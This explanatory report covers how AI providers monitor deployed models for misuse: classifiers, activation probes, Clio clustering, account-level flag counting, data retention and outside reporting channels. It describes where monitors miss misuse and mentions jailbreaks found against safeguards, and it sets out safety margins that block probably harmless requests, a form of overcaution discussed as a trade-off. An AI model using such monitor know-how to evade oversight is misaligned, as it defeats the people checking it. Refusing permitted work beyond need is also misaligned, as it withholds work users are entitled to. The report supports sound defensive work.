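# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse: outside reports and usage controls

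## What post-deployment monitoring is and who can see misuse

Post-deployment monitoring means observing and measuring a released AI system while people use it. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives others access to it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Providers monitor their models partly to keep the service working and partly to find and stop people who use the models for fraud, hacking, harassment or other harm.

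Providers test their models before release, but no test covers every use, and some harm shows only in live use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for NIST, the US standards agency, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, gives several reasons why tests fall short. Testers work in controlled settings, and a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Customers build models into larger products and workflows that the usual tests do not measure. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that nobody can anticipate some situations, such as the consequences of two AI systems interacting. Misuse brings a further difficulty, since the user is often trying to get round whatever the testers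 prepared for.

### How the practice grew

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) described providers as "fairly 'hands-off'" about what customers did with rented models, and proposed an automated detector that would search usage records and pick out cases for closer review. OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020, with a waitlist. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company controlled use by reviewing what customers meant to build, setting quotas on tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and imposing rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send or how much text they may process in a given time.

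OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It also capped the length of answers, because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Meanwhile, the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3, its language model at the time, for a much wider range of purposes. These uses included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which OpenAI had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

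Practice has changed a lot since then. OpenAI began publishing reports on the offenders it caught in February 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a total of over 40 networks by that October. That total includes only what the company found and chose to report, so it doesn't measure how much the company missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes two influence operations that used invented journalists and a think tank as cover. Companies still vet customers in advance for some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for example, restricts Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners.

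### From signal to correction

Handling a case of misuse takes six steps. A signal flags a user or a conversation. Someone checks whether the signal is right, and someone with the authority to respond decides what to do. The provider then restricts the user or the model. It may also have to notify others, such as victims, the police or another company. Finally, it corrects the safeguards that failed to prevent the misuse.

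OpenAI's published procedure starts with signals from automated detection and from reports by users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context, together with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may ban the same person's other accounts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal, and OpenAI revises its models, detection methods and criteria for escalation as it learns from cases. The published procedure doesn't include figures on how often each step happens or how long it takes.

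The order can vary. A provider facing an urgent threat may suspend an account first and check afterwards, and an appeal sends a decided case back for another review. Developers also have work to do before any signal arrives. A 2023 paper on "deployment corrections", summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, puts preparation before monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a restriction and who may order one. Otherwise, staff have to argue about who has authority while the harm continues.

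### The terms

Misuse is use of a model that breaks the provider's usage policy and causes or risks harm. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred.

A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, shows how flaws, misuse and incidents differ. If a researcher discovers a jailbreak in authorised testing and reports it to the provider, the provider has learned of a flaw, but harm need not have occurred. If a thief uses the same jailbreak to write malware and infects a hospital's computers, that is both misuse and an incident. A swindler who asks a model to translate a love letter doesn't need a flaw. The model translates correctly, as it would for anyone, so no repair to its translation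 would stop him. Telling him apart from honest users requires information about the account or the person who receives the letter.

Providers use classifiers to find suspicious use among millions of requests. These are smaller automated systems that label a request, an answer or an account as harmful or not. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a classifier that assigned each text a type of harm and a level of confidence. A false positive is a harmless request or account that the classifier flags as harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful cases that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

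Suppose fraudsters hold 100 of a provider's accounts, and a classifier flags 80 accounts, of which 60 belong to fraudsters. Its recall is 60 per cent (60 of 100) and its precision is 75 per cent (60 of 80). The other 20 flagged accounts are false positives. In real traffic, where harmful use is rare, false positives can easily outnumber true ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a trade-off between the two measures, in which systems tuned for high recall often refuse harmless requests too. A provider can estimate precision by having staff check the flagged accounts. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the 40 fraudsters' accounts that the classifier missed, and outside reports are one of the few ways to learn that those accounts exist.

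A usage control is any restriction on who may use a deployed model, how much, or for what. Examples include rate limits, account bans, and withdrawing a model from all users.

### Who sees what

Each party to a case of misuse holds a different part of the evidence. One party is the deployer, a business that builds a product on a provider's model and has its own end users.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
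|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, answers, account details, patterns across its own accounts | Whether anyone sent the text on, who received it, what they lost |
| Deployer | Its own end users and what they do in its product | Similar behaviour at other deployers |
| Cloud host | Traffic to the models it hosts, and text for as long as it keeps it | The deployer's end users as people, or the harm |
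| Victim | The messages and the loss | Whether an AI model wrote the messages, and which one |
| Bank | The payment and the account that received it | The prompts, and usually the conversation behind the payment |
| Social network or messaging service | The offender's profile, contacts and complaints about him | How he produced his text |
| Police | Complaints, sometimes from many victims | The prompts, unless a provider hands them over |

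Even the provider may see only some of an operation's prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models.

Contract terms determine what a cloud host can see, and in 2026 these terms changed within months. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. In April, Bedrock's abuse detection was fully automated, and AWS stored no prompts or outputs and had no person read them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June, customers had to agree to let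 Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS has since replaced that rule, and under its *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the text for up to 30 days and Anthropic does not receive it. The November 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS staff may review traffic that classifiers flag.

For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, Bedrock keeps nothing, so if a bank asks a week later about a suspicious message, neither AWS nor Anthropic has any text from Bedrock to compare it with. Only the deployer's own logs could help. Many businesses want zero retention because their prompts contain confidential material. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic justifies keeping data by arguing that finding an attack can require linking behaviour across several sessions, users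 and accounts. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic's compromise is to let business customers store the data in their own cloud systems while Anthropic's software monitors it there. On Bedrock, customers eligible for that programme have zero retention until the end of December 2026.

An invented case shows how dividing evidence among organisations can hinder an investigation. On 1 March a man who calls himself Daniel starts writing to a retired teacher on a messaging service, which sees a new account that writes to many strangers. He asks a chatbot to translate his friendly notes into good English, and later to draft a polite letter about an "account activation fee". The chatbot's provider sees a customer who translates a great deal, as many honest customers do. On 12 April the teacher transfers £18,000 to a fake trading platform, and her bank sees a payment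 that she authorised herself. On 20 April she takes screenshots to the police, who can see the fraud but can't tell whether Daniel used a chatbot, or which one.

The same sentences appear in the screenshots and in the provider's logs, so anyone who could compare the two would have strong evidence against the account. To arrange that comparison, the police or the messaging service must suspect the right provider and know whom to contact there. The provider must also still have the text. If it deletes text after 30 days, then by 20 April it will have deleted everything from before 21 March, including Daniel's first twenty days of messages.

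OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a real investigation that followed a similar path. Acting on a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. OpenAI could see how the scammers translated messages and forged documents, and it judged from their communications that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI does not say whether its own detectors had already flagged any of the accounts, so the case shows that the lead helped but not what OpenAI would have missed without it.

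Who should combine the evidence is unsettled. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for remedying incidents and, if monitoring finds something, "who can act on it?" *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments are best placed to lead because AI companies are limited in what they can do. Stein and Dunlop also want regulators to receive more information, but they warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

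### Consumer apps, APIs and open-weight models

A provider has the most control in its own consumer app. The person who types the prompt holds the account, so the provider can read the conversation, question the user and close the account without affecting anyone else's. It usually also has a record. Anthropic, for example, already kept inputs and outputs from its consumer plans before it introduced the 2026 rules for business customers.

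When a provider offers a model through an API, a deployer often stands between the provider and the person using the model. OpenAI observed in 2022 that the "user" of its API might be the developer of an application or someone using that application, depending on context. If one of a deployer's 10,000 customers is a fraudster, the provider may see only requests from a single business account, and suspending that account would also cut off the other 9,999. To act against the fraudster alone, the provider needs the deployer's help to identify that customer. A cloud host adds another intermediary. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email questions to the address on the customer's AWS account and may suspend access if nobody replies. A deployer that doesn't read that mailbox can therefore lose its service because of one end user's conduct.

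Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer receives no prompts and has no account to close. A participant in the NIST workshops called such open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) discusses how developers can embed a hidden pattern, or watermark, in the weights to trace which model was involved after harm has occurred. Tracing does not stop the use, and the report warns that overly broad tracking could put legitimate research and users under surveillance.

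A business that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it has user accounts and can inspect prompts, so it is its customers' provider and can apply the same controls. Someone who runs the model on a private computer has no provider, so an offender banned by other companies can continue the misuse that way.

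## Detecting misuse in a provider's own traffic

A large provider handles far more conversations than its staff could read, so it uses automated systems to select the few that people should examine. Fast checks that need little computation run on all traffic, and slower ones that need more run on whatever those flag. In April 2026, OpenAI listed classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its tools. Microsoft describes a similar sequence in its documentation for Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models. As of July 2025, Azure's systems classified prompts and answers, scored each customer's pattern of use, had a language model check suspicious cases and passed uncertain ones to staff.

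### From known files to whole accounts

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. When a user uploads an image, the provider can compare its hash with the hashes of known illegal images, such as child sexual abuse material. The comparison is fast and nobody has to view the image, but it finds only material that someone has already catalogued. A blocklist works in a similar way with words, web addresses or other items that the provider has chosen to stop or inspect. It matches a word regardless of why someone typed it, so a list that includes the name of a poison will flag crime novels and toxicology lectures as well as murder plans.

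Classifiers sort text by its meaning, and many of them act during the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, describes a two-tier system for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a reasoning model trained for the purpose compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks anything in a high-risk category. If a student asked how viruses spread, the reasoning model would check the answer and could let it through.

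OpenAI added classifiers for the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. These classifiers read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then resumes or ends.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how much traffic each stage of such a system handled when Anthropic ran one in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The first stage was a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and sums the results into a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more accurate classifier, and the system as a whole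 flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Out of 10 million queries, that would mean 550,000 extra checks and 5,000 refusals. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to another check. The two stages together added about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on everything.

Some checks can run after the conversation ends. On Azure, a language model may review a sample of the flagged text to confirm or correct the classifier's judgement. Such a model can apply a written policy and consider the surrounding messages more thoroughly than a filter that must respond within a fraction of a second.

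Other misuse shows only in an account's history. Microsoft scores a customer's traffic on how often it contains harmful content, how severe that content is and whether the problem is growing. Signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, raise the score. An account's history can also change how the provider treats later requests from that account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, and the monitoring systems examine more context for those accounts.

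Deployers can help an API provider tell their end users apart. OpenAI lets deployers attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that OpenAI can keep a separate history for each end user and act against one without affecting the others. The identifier is optional, so this works only for deployers that choose to send it.

Providers also look for links between accounts, partly because a banned user may open a new one. OpenAI tries to detect and stop these new accounts. It keeps some details of its safeguards private because publishing them could help attackers, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well such methods work. Providers can also find linked accounts by looking for many users doing the same unusual thing, and more is public about this method.

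### Summarising conversations by the million

Anthropic's Clio detects misuse by grouping similar conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorts the embeddings into groups, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from broad categories such as "writing assistance" to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

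In ordinary use, four measures protect privacy:

- The model leaves private details out of the conversation summaries.
- Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model leaves private details out of the group descriptions too.
- Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final groups. On about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

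When investigating misuse, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, since a network of offenders may consist of only a few accounts. It can also trace the results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. In one run, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. Other runs exposed a network producing sexual role-play from one shared, complex prompt, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

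Clio also helps when a provider doesn't yet know what to look for. Anthropic ran it after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

Clio is poor at finding rare events because it depends on many conversations being similar, so a single request for help with a weapon may never form a group. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a type of misuse is absent. Anthropic doesn't punish accounts automatically based on a group alone.

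Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Looking at hundreds of clicks might show which, though a single click can't. A model therefore summarises each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries into a report on the user's overall activity, with a harm rating and references to the exchanges that support it.

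A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the exchanges it refers to, along with a random sample of others in case the report includes only the incriminating parts. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96 per cent accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. They found the reports on overall activity harder to grade. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically described. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it had found in live use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

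### Human reviewers

OpenAI has people review flags because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user intended. Microsoft uses human reviewers more sparingly. On Azure, a model reviews the flagged text by default, and staff may step in when the model isn't confident enough or isn't available.

Investigators can also start without an automated flag. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from intelligence partners and public sources as well as the company's own tools and enforcement staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this work as a safety net for harm that routine detection misses. In one case, a user had Claude rewrite a data-gathering tool, write scripts to collect web addresses and improve a search interface. A legitimate developer might ask for any of these, but together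 they were part of an attempt to break into security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic banned the account but couldn't confirm whether any break-in had succeeded.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because harmful use is rare, even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless conversations. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones (its recall) and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It catches 90 harmful conversations but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

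The provider can send all these flagged conversations to a slower model that also has 90 per cent recall but wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful conversations still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the slower model | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reading everything the classifier flagged would take about 840 hours. Reading only the flags that remain after the slower model filters them would take about 15. However, the slower model also filters out nine harmful conversations that the classifier caught, so the system now misses 19 of the 100.

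Precision also depends on how common the misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,000 of them and its precision would be about 47 per cent before any further check. On a test set that was half harmful and half harmless, its precision would be 99.9 per cent. A provider therefore can't expect the precision measured on a balanced test set to hold in live traffic.

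### Published error rates

Developers publish only some of the figures needed for this calculation. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8 per cent in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity, but it gives no false-positive rate. The figures come from a deliberately difficult test set of borderline cases from live traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples. Recall may be higher for cruder misuse and may be lower against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks in every round of its tests that worked across many cybersecurity requests. It often found them within hours, although it had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find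 similar ones.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra shows the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. These results count evasive answers as refusals, so they measure the model and its safeguards together. The 4.7 per cent comes from a biology test, and most of a provider's traffic has nothing to do with biology.

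Anthropic has used Clio to look for its classifiers' mistakes in live traffic. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they diverged, the researchers found that the classifiers had flagged only 60 per cent of conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the model's ratings as the correct answers, so these percentages suggest likely gaps but don't measure recall. Claude may also have refused some requests the classifiers missed.

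### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the provider flags texts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold flags more conversations, both harmful and harmless. In the example of 10 million conversations, suppose a lower threshold raised recall from 90 to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The provider would catch five more harmful conversations and wrongly flag 40,000 more harmless ones, or 8,000 for each additional harmful conversation caught.

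How many false flags are acceptable depends on the harm and on what a flag leads to. Giving 8,000 people a slightly worse answer may be acceptable if it stops one attempt to make a biological weapon, but suspending 8,000 accounts to stop one spammer would not be. A provider can therefore set a low threshold for sending a conversation to another check, a higher one for blocking an answer and a much higher one for acting against an account.

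A provider can set a classifier's thresholds by first deciding how many false positives to tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, set limits on false positives in several collections of harmless requests and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the resulting system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

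With Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic accepted far more false positives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security weaknesses, which could come from an attacker or a defender. The classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so that fewer harmful requests get through. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

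The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. If the blocked area extends well into harmless territory, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks only harmless responses. Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. One of them, reported by Amazon researchers, had led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

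The margin means worse answers for Fable 5 users. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, so most people still get some answer. The loss is large in sensitive subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures. That moved it from second place to 94th. The test has many questions of the kind that the classifiers are meant to catch, so the drop greatly overstates the effect on everyday use, but it is a fair guide to the effect on scientists.

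A provider can block fewer queries as its classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

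Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful research and dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm. The announcement doesn't say what share it catches, so readers can't tell whether reducing false positives made the classifier miss more of this research. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

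### Counting flags on an account

Since single flags are so often wrong, a provider might act only when an account has collected several. Take a rule that sends an account to a reviewer after three flags, with the same false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A harmless account with 200 conversations can expect 0.2 false flags. If each error is independent of the others, its chance of collecting at least three is:

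1 − (0.999²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.001² × 0.999¹⁹⁸) ≈ 0.0011

The three terms in brackets are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags, and 19,900 is the number of ways to pick two conversations out of 200. The result is about 0.11 per cent. Acting on a single flag would catch about 18 per cent of such accounts.

If an account has 20 harmful conversations and the classifier has a 50 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of fewer than three flags is (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰, or about 0.02 per cent, so the account almost always reaches the three-flag threshold. A provider that looks at the whole account can therefore identify a persistent offender very reliably, even with a mediocre classifier.

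The three-flag rule should account for volume, for instance by counting flags per hundred conversations, because a harmless account with 2,000 conversations has about a 32 per cent chance of reaching three flags. The provider also should not wait for three flags if the first concerns a bomb. Microsoft's scoring handles such cases by weighing severity as well as frequency.

A more serious problem is that errors fall repeatedly on the same people. A novelist writing about a poisoner asks about poison every day, and an employee who tests a company's security spends all week asking questions that resemble an attacker's. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several kinds of conversation, including requests for CV advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They suggest that the classifiers may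 have flagged CV requests because CVs contain a lot of personal information, which also appears in attempts to track or target someone.

A provider that looks only at its classifier's average error rate can greatly underestimate how many harmless accounts will be flagged repeatedly. Suppose there are a million harmless accounts with 200 conversations each. If every conversation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, about 1,100 accounts reach three flags. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the accounts belong to novelists, security staff and others whose conversations are flagged 5 per cent of the time, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.05 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but about 10,100 accounts reach three flags, roughly nine times as many. Nearly all of them belong to the small group, and almost every account in that group is among them.

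A second detector can also repeat the first one's errors. The slower model in the earlier example removed 99 per cent of the false flags, but it might make the same mistakes as the classifier if it had learned from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of a classifier and an activation probe. Combining a classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The experiment measured missed attacks, so it doesn't show how well different detectors would clear one another's false flags, but it supports using a second check that works differently from the first.

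### What 832 banned accounts revealed

Once a provider has found offenders, it can study them to improve its detectors. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched its actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

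They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that a user who built working malware but had no known victim would not score zero. The researchers wanted to find such users before there was a victim.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 560 accounts, or 67.3 per cent, used it to help develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers in a network the attacker has already entered. Lateral movement was the strongest sign of high risk among the techniques. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

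The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and some changes in their activity are consistent with that. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9 per cent more common, while phishing, a way of getting in, fell by 8.6 per cent.

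The way Anthropic chose the accounts could partly explain the rise. It selected the 832 from the accounts it had banned because it had enough detail about them, and users with long, elaborate operations probably leave more detail than those who try something once. Nobody can study the accounts that Anthropic failed to catch. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores even if attackers behaved as before. Although the study is good evidence of what some attackers do with Claude, it is much weaker evidence of how attackers in general are changing.

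Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The operators of a spying campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Unlike those accounts, the campaign's operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A rule that only counts suspicious actions would have ranked their account alongside much less dangerous ones.

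In response, Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most associated with high scores, according to Guru and colleagues, and is developing signals for attacks that an AI system carries out by itself over many steps. On its most capable models, it now blocks requests such as ransomware development or mass data theft as they arrive. It sends riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies security professionals, which should also reduce how often they are wrongly flagged. The study reports no before-and-after test of these changes.

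### Retention, staff access and exemptions

Apart from classifiers that act during a conversation, most of these methods need stored text, at least for a while. If a provider deletes an account's flags along with the text after 30 days, the three-flag rule covers only the past month. The provider could keep each flag's date, category and score for longer to preserve the count, but a reviewer would have to judge the older flags without seeing what the user wrote.

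Providers also limit who may read the text. On Azure, Microsoft allows only authorised employees on secure workstations to see flagged prompts and answers, and a team manager must approve each request for access. For services that customers run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there. When a language model reviews the text, the monitoring system doesn't store it. OpenAI also limits its reviewers' access and has them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules.

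Summaries need the same protection as the original conversations, because a summary of everything one person has done may reveal more than any single message. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to both. Even summaries that combine data from many users carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could be extracted from the kind that Clio produces.

Some customers are exempt from part of the monitoring. A business that handles very sensitive data on Azure can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which no person reviews its prompts. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. It still notifies these customers of suspected abuse, and they must respond to avoid losing service. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from its Clio investigations, so a network of offenders among their end users would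 not appear in the groups Clio produces.

The case for these exemptions is that the customers are known organisations with lawful reasons for secrecy, such as a hospital's duty of confidentiality to its patients. A provider can check the organisation before granting an exemption, but it usually can't check everyone who will use the organisation's product, so it may leave the organisation's own staff to read suspicious conversations.

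## Setting up channels for reports from outside

Outside reports can reveal misuse that a provider's detectors miss and harm that its logs don't show. But a channel that suits a security researcher may be useless to a frightened person who has never had an account with the provider.

### Who reports, and how

| Reporter | What they can add | Suitable channel | What the provider needs in order to act |
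|---|---|---|---|
| User | A harmful answer, minutes after it appeared | Button in the product | The conversation and what was wrong with it |
| Victim or bystander | The harm, and often the offender's identity | Web form that needs no account | Offender's name, email address or phone number; exact copies of messages, with dates; any immediate danger |
| Deployer | Its own logs and the end user's identity | Named contact | The end user's identifier, times of the requests, steps already taken |
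| Security researcher | A repeatable way past the safeguards | Form with a published policy, or a bounty | Model and version, how the researcher reached it, the prompts, how often they work, plans to publish |
| Another company | Linked accounts, or the same attack on its own service | Named contact | Account details, sample text, limits on sharing it |
| Government | Intelligence, or complaints from many victims | Named contact who can answer at any hour | Which agency is asking, how urgent the matter is, whom the provider may tell |
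| Incident database | Similar cases at other companies | Monitored email address | The original sources behind the entry |

A report button works for users because the provider already holds the conversation and can attach it automatically. A victim can't identify the conversation because she has never seen it. The retired teacher in the earlier example has only screenshots of Daniel's messages, so a form for victims should ask for the exact text she received, which the provider can search for in its logs. The form should also ask near the top whether anyone is in danger. As soon as a credible report arrives, the provider needs to stop any scheduled deletion of the account's records.

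Deployers and other companies may have much more to send, including logs and lists of accounts, and their lawyers will want to know who will see them. A named contact lets both sides settle that before an emergency. Another company's evidence may also be detailed enough to test. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities.

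Messages from governments need some care because criminals impersonate officials, as the scammers in Cambodia did. The provider can call the agency's published number to verify a message before acting on it.

Security researchers often look for a file called security.txt, which many companies publish at a standard place on their websites. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and a policy, and it expires on 31 December 2026, which gives someone a reason to check that the links still work. Reporting links do change, and Anthropic has closed one of its programmes on HackerOne, a company that manages vulnerability reports for other businesses, and now sends reporters to a different one. Researchers also want to know what will happen to their reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises people who report security flaws in good faith a prompt evaluation, confirmation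 if the company decides the flaw exists, and help with publishing safely.

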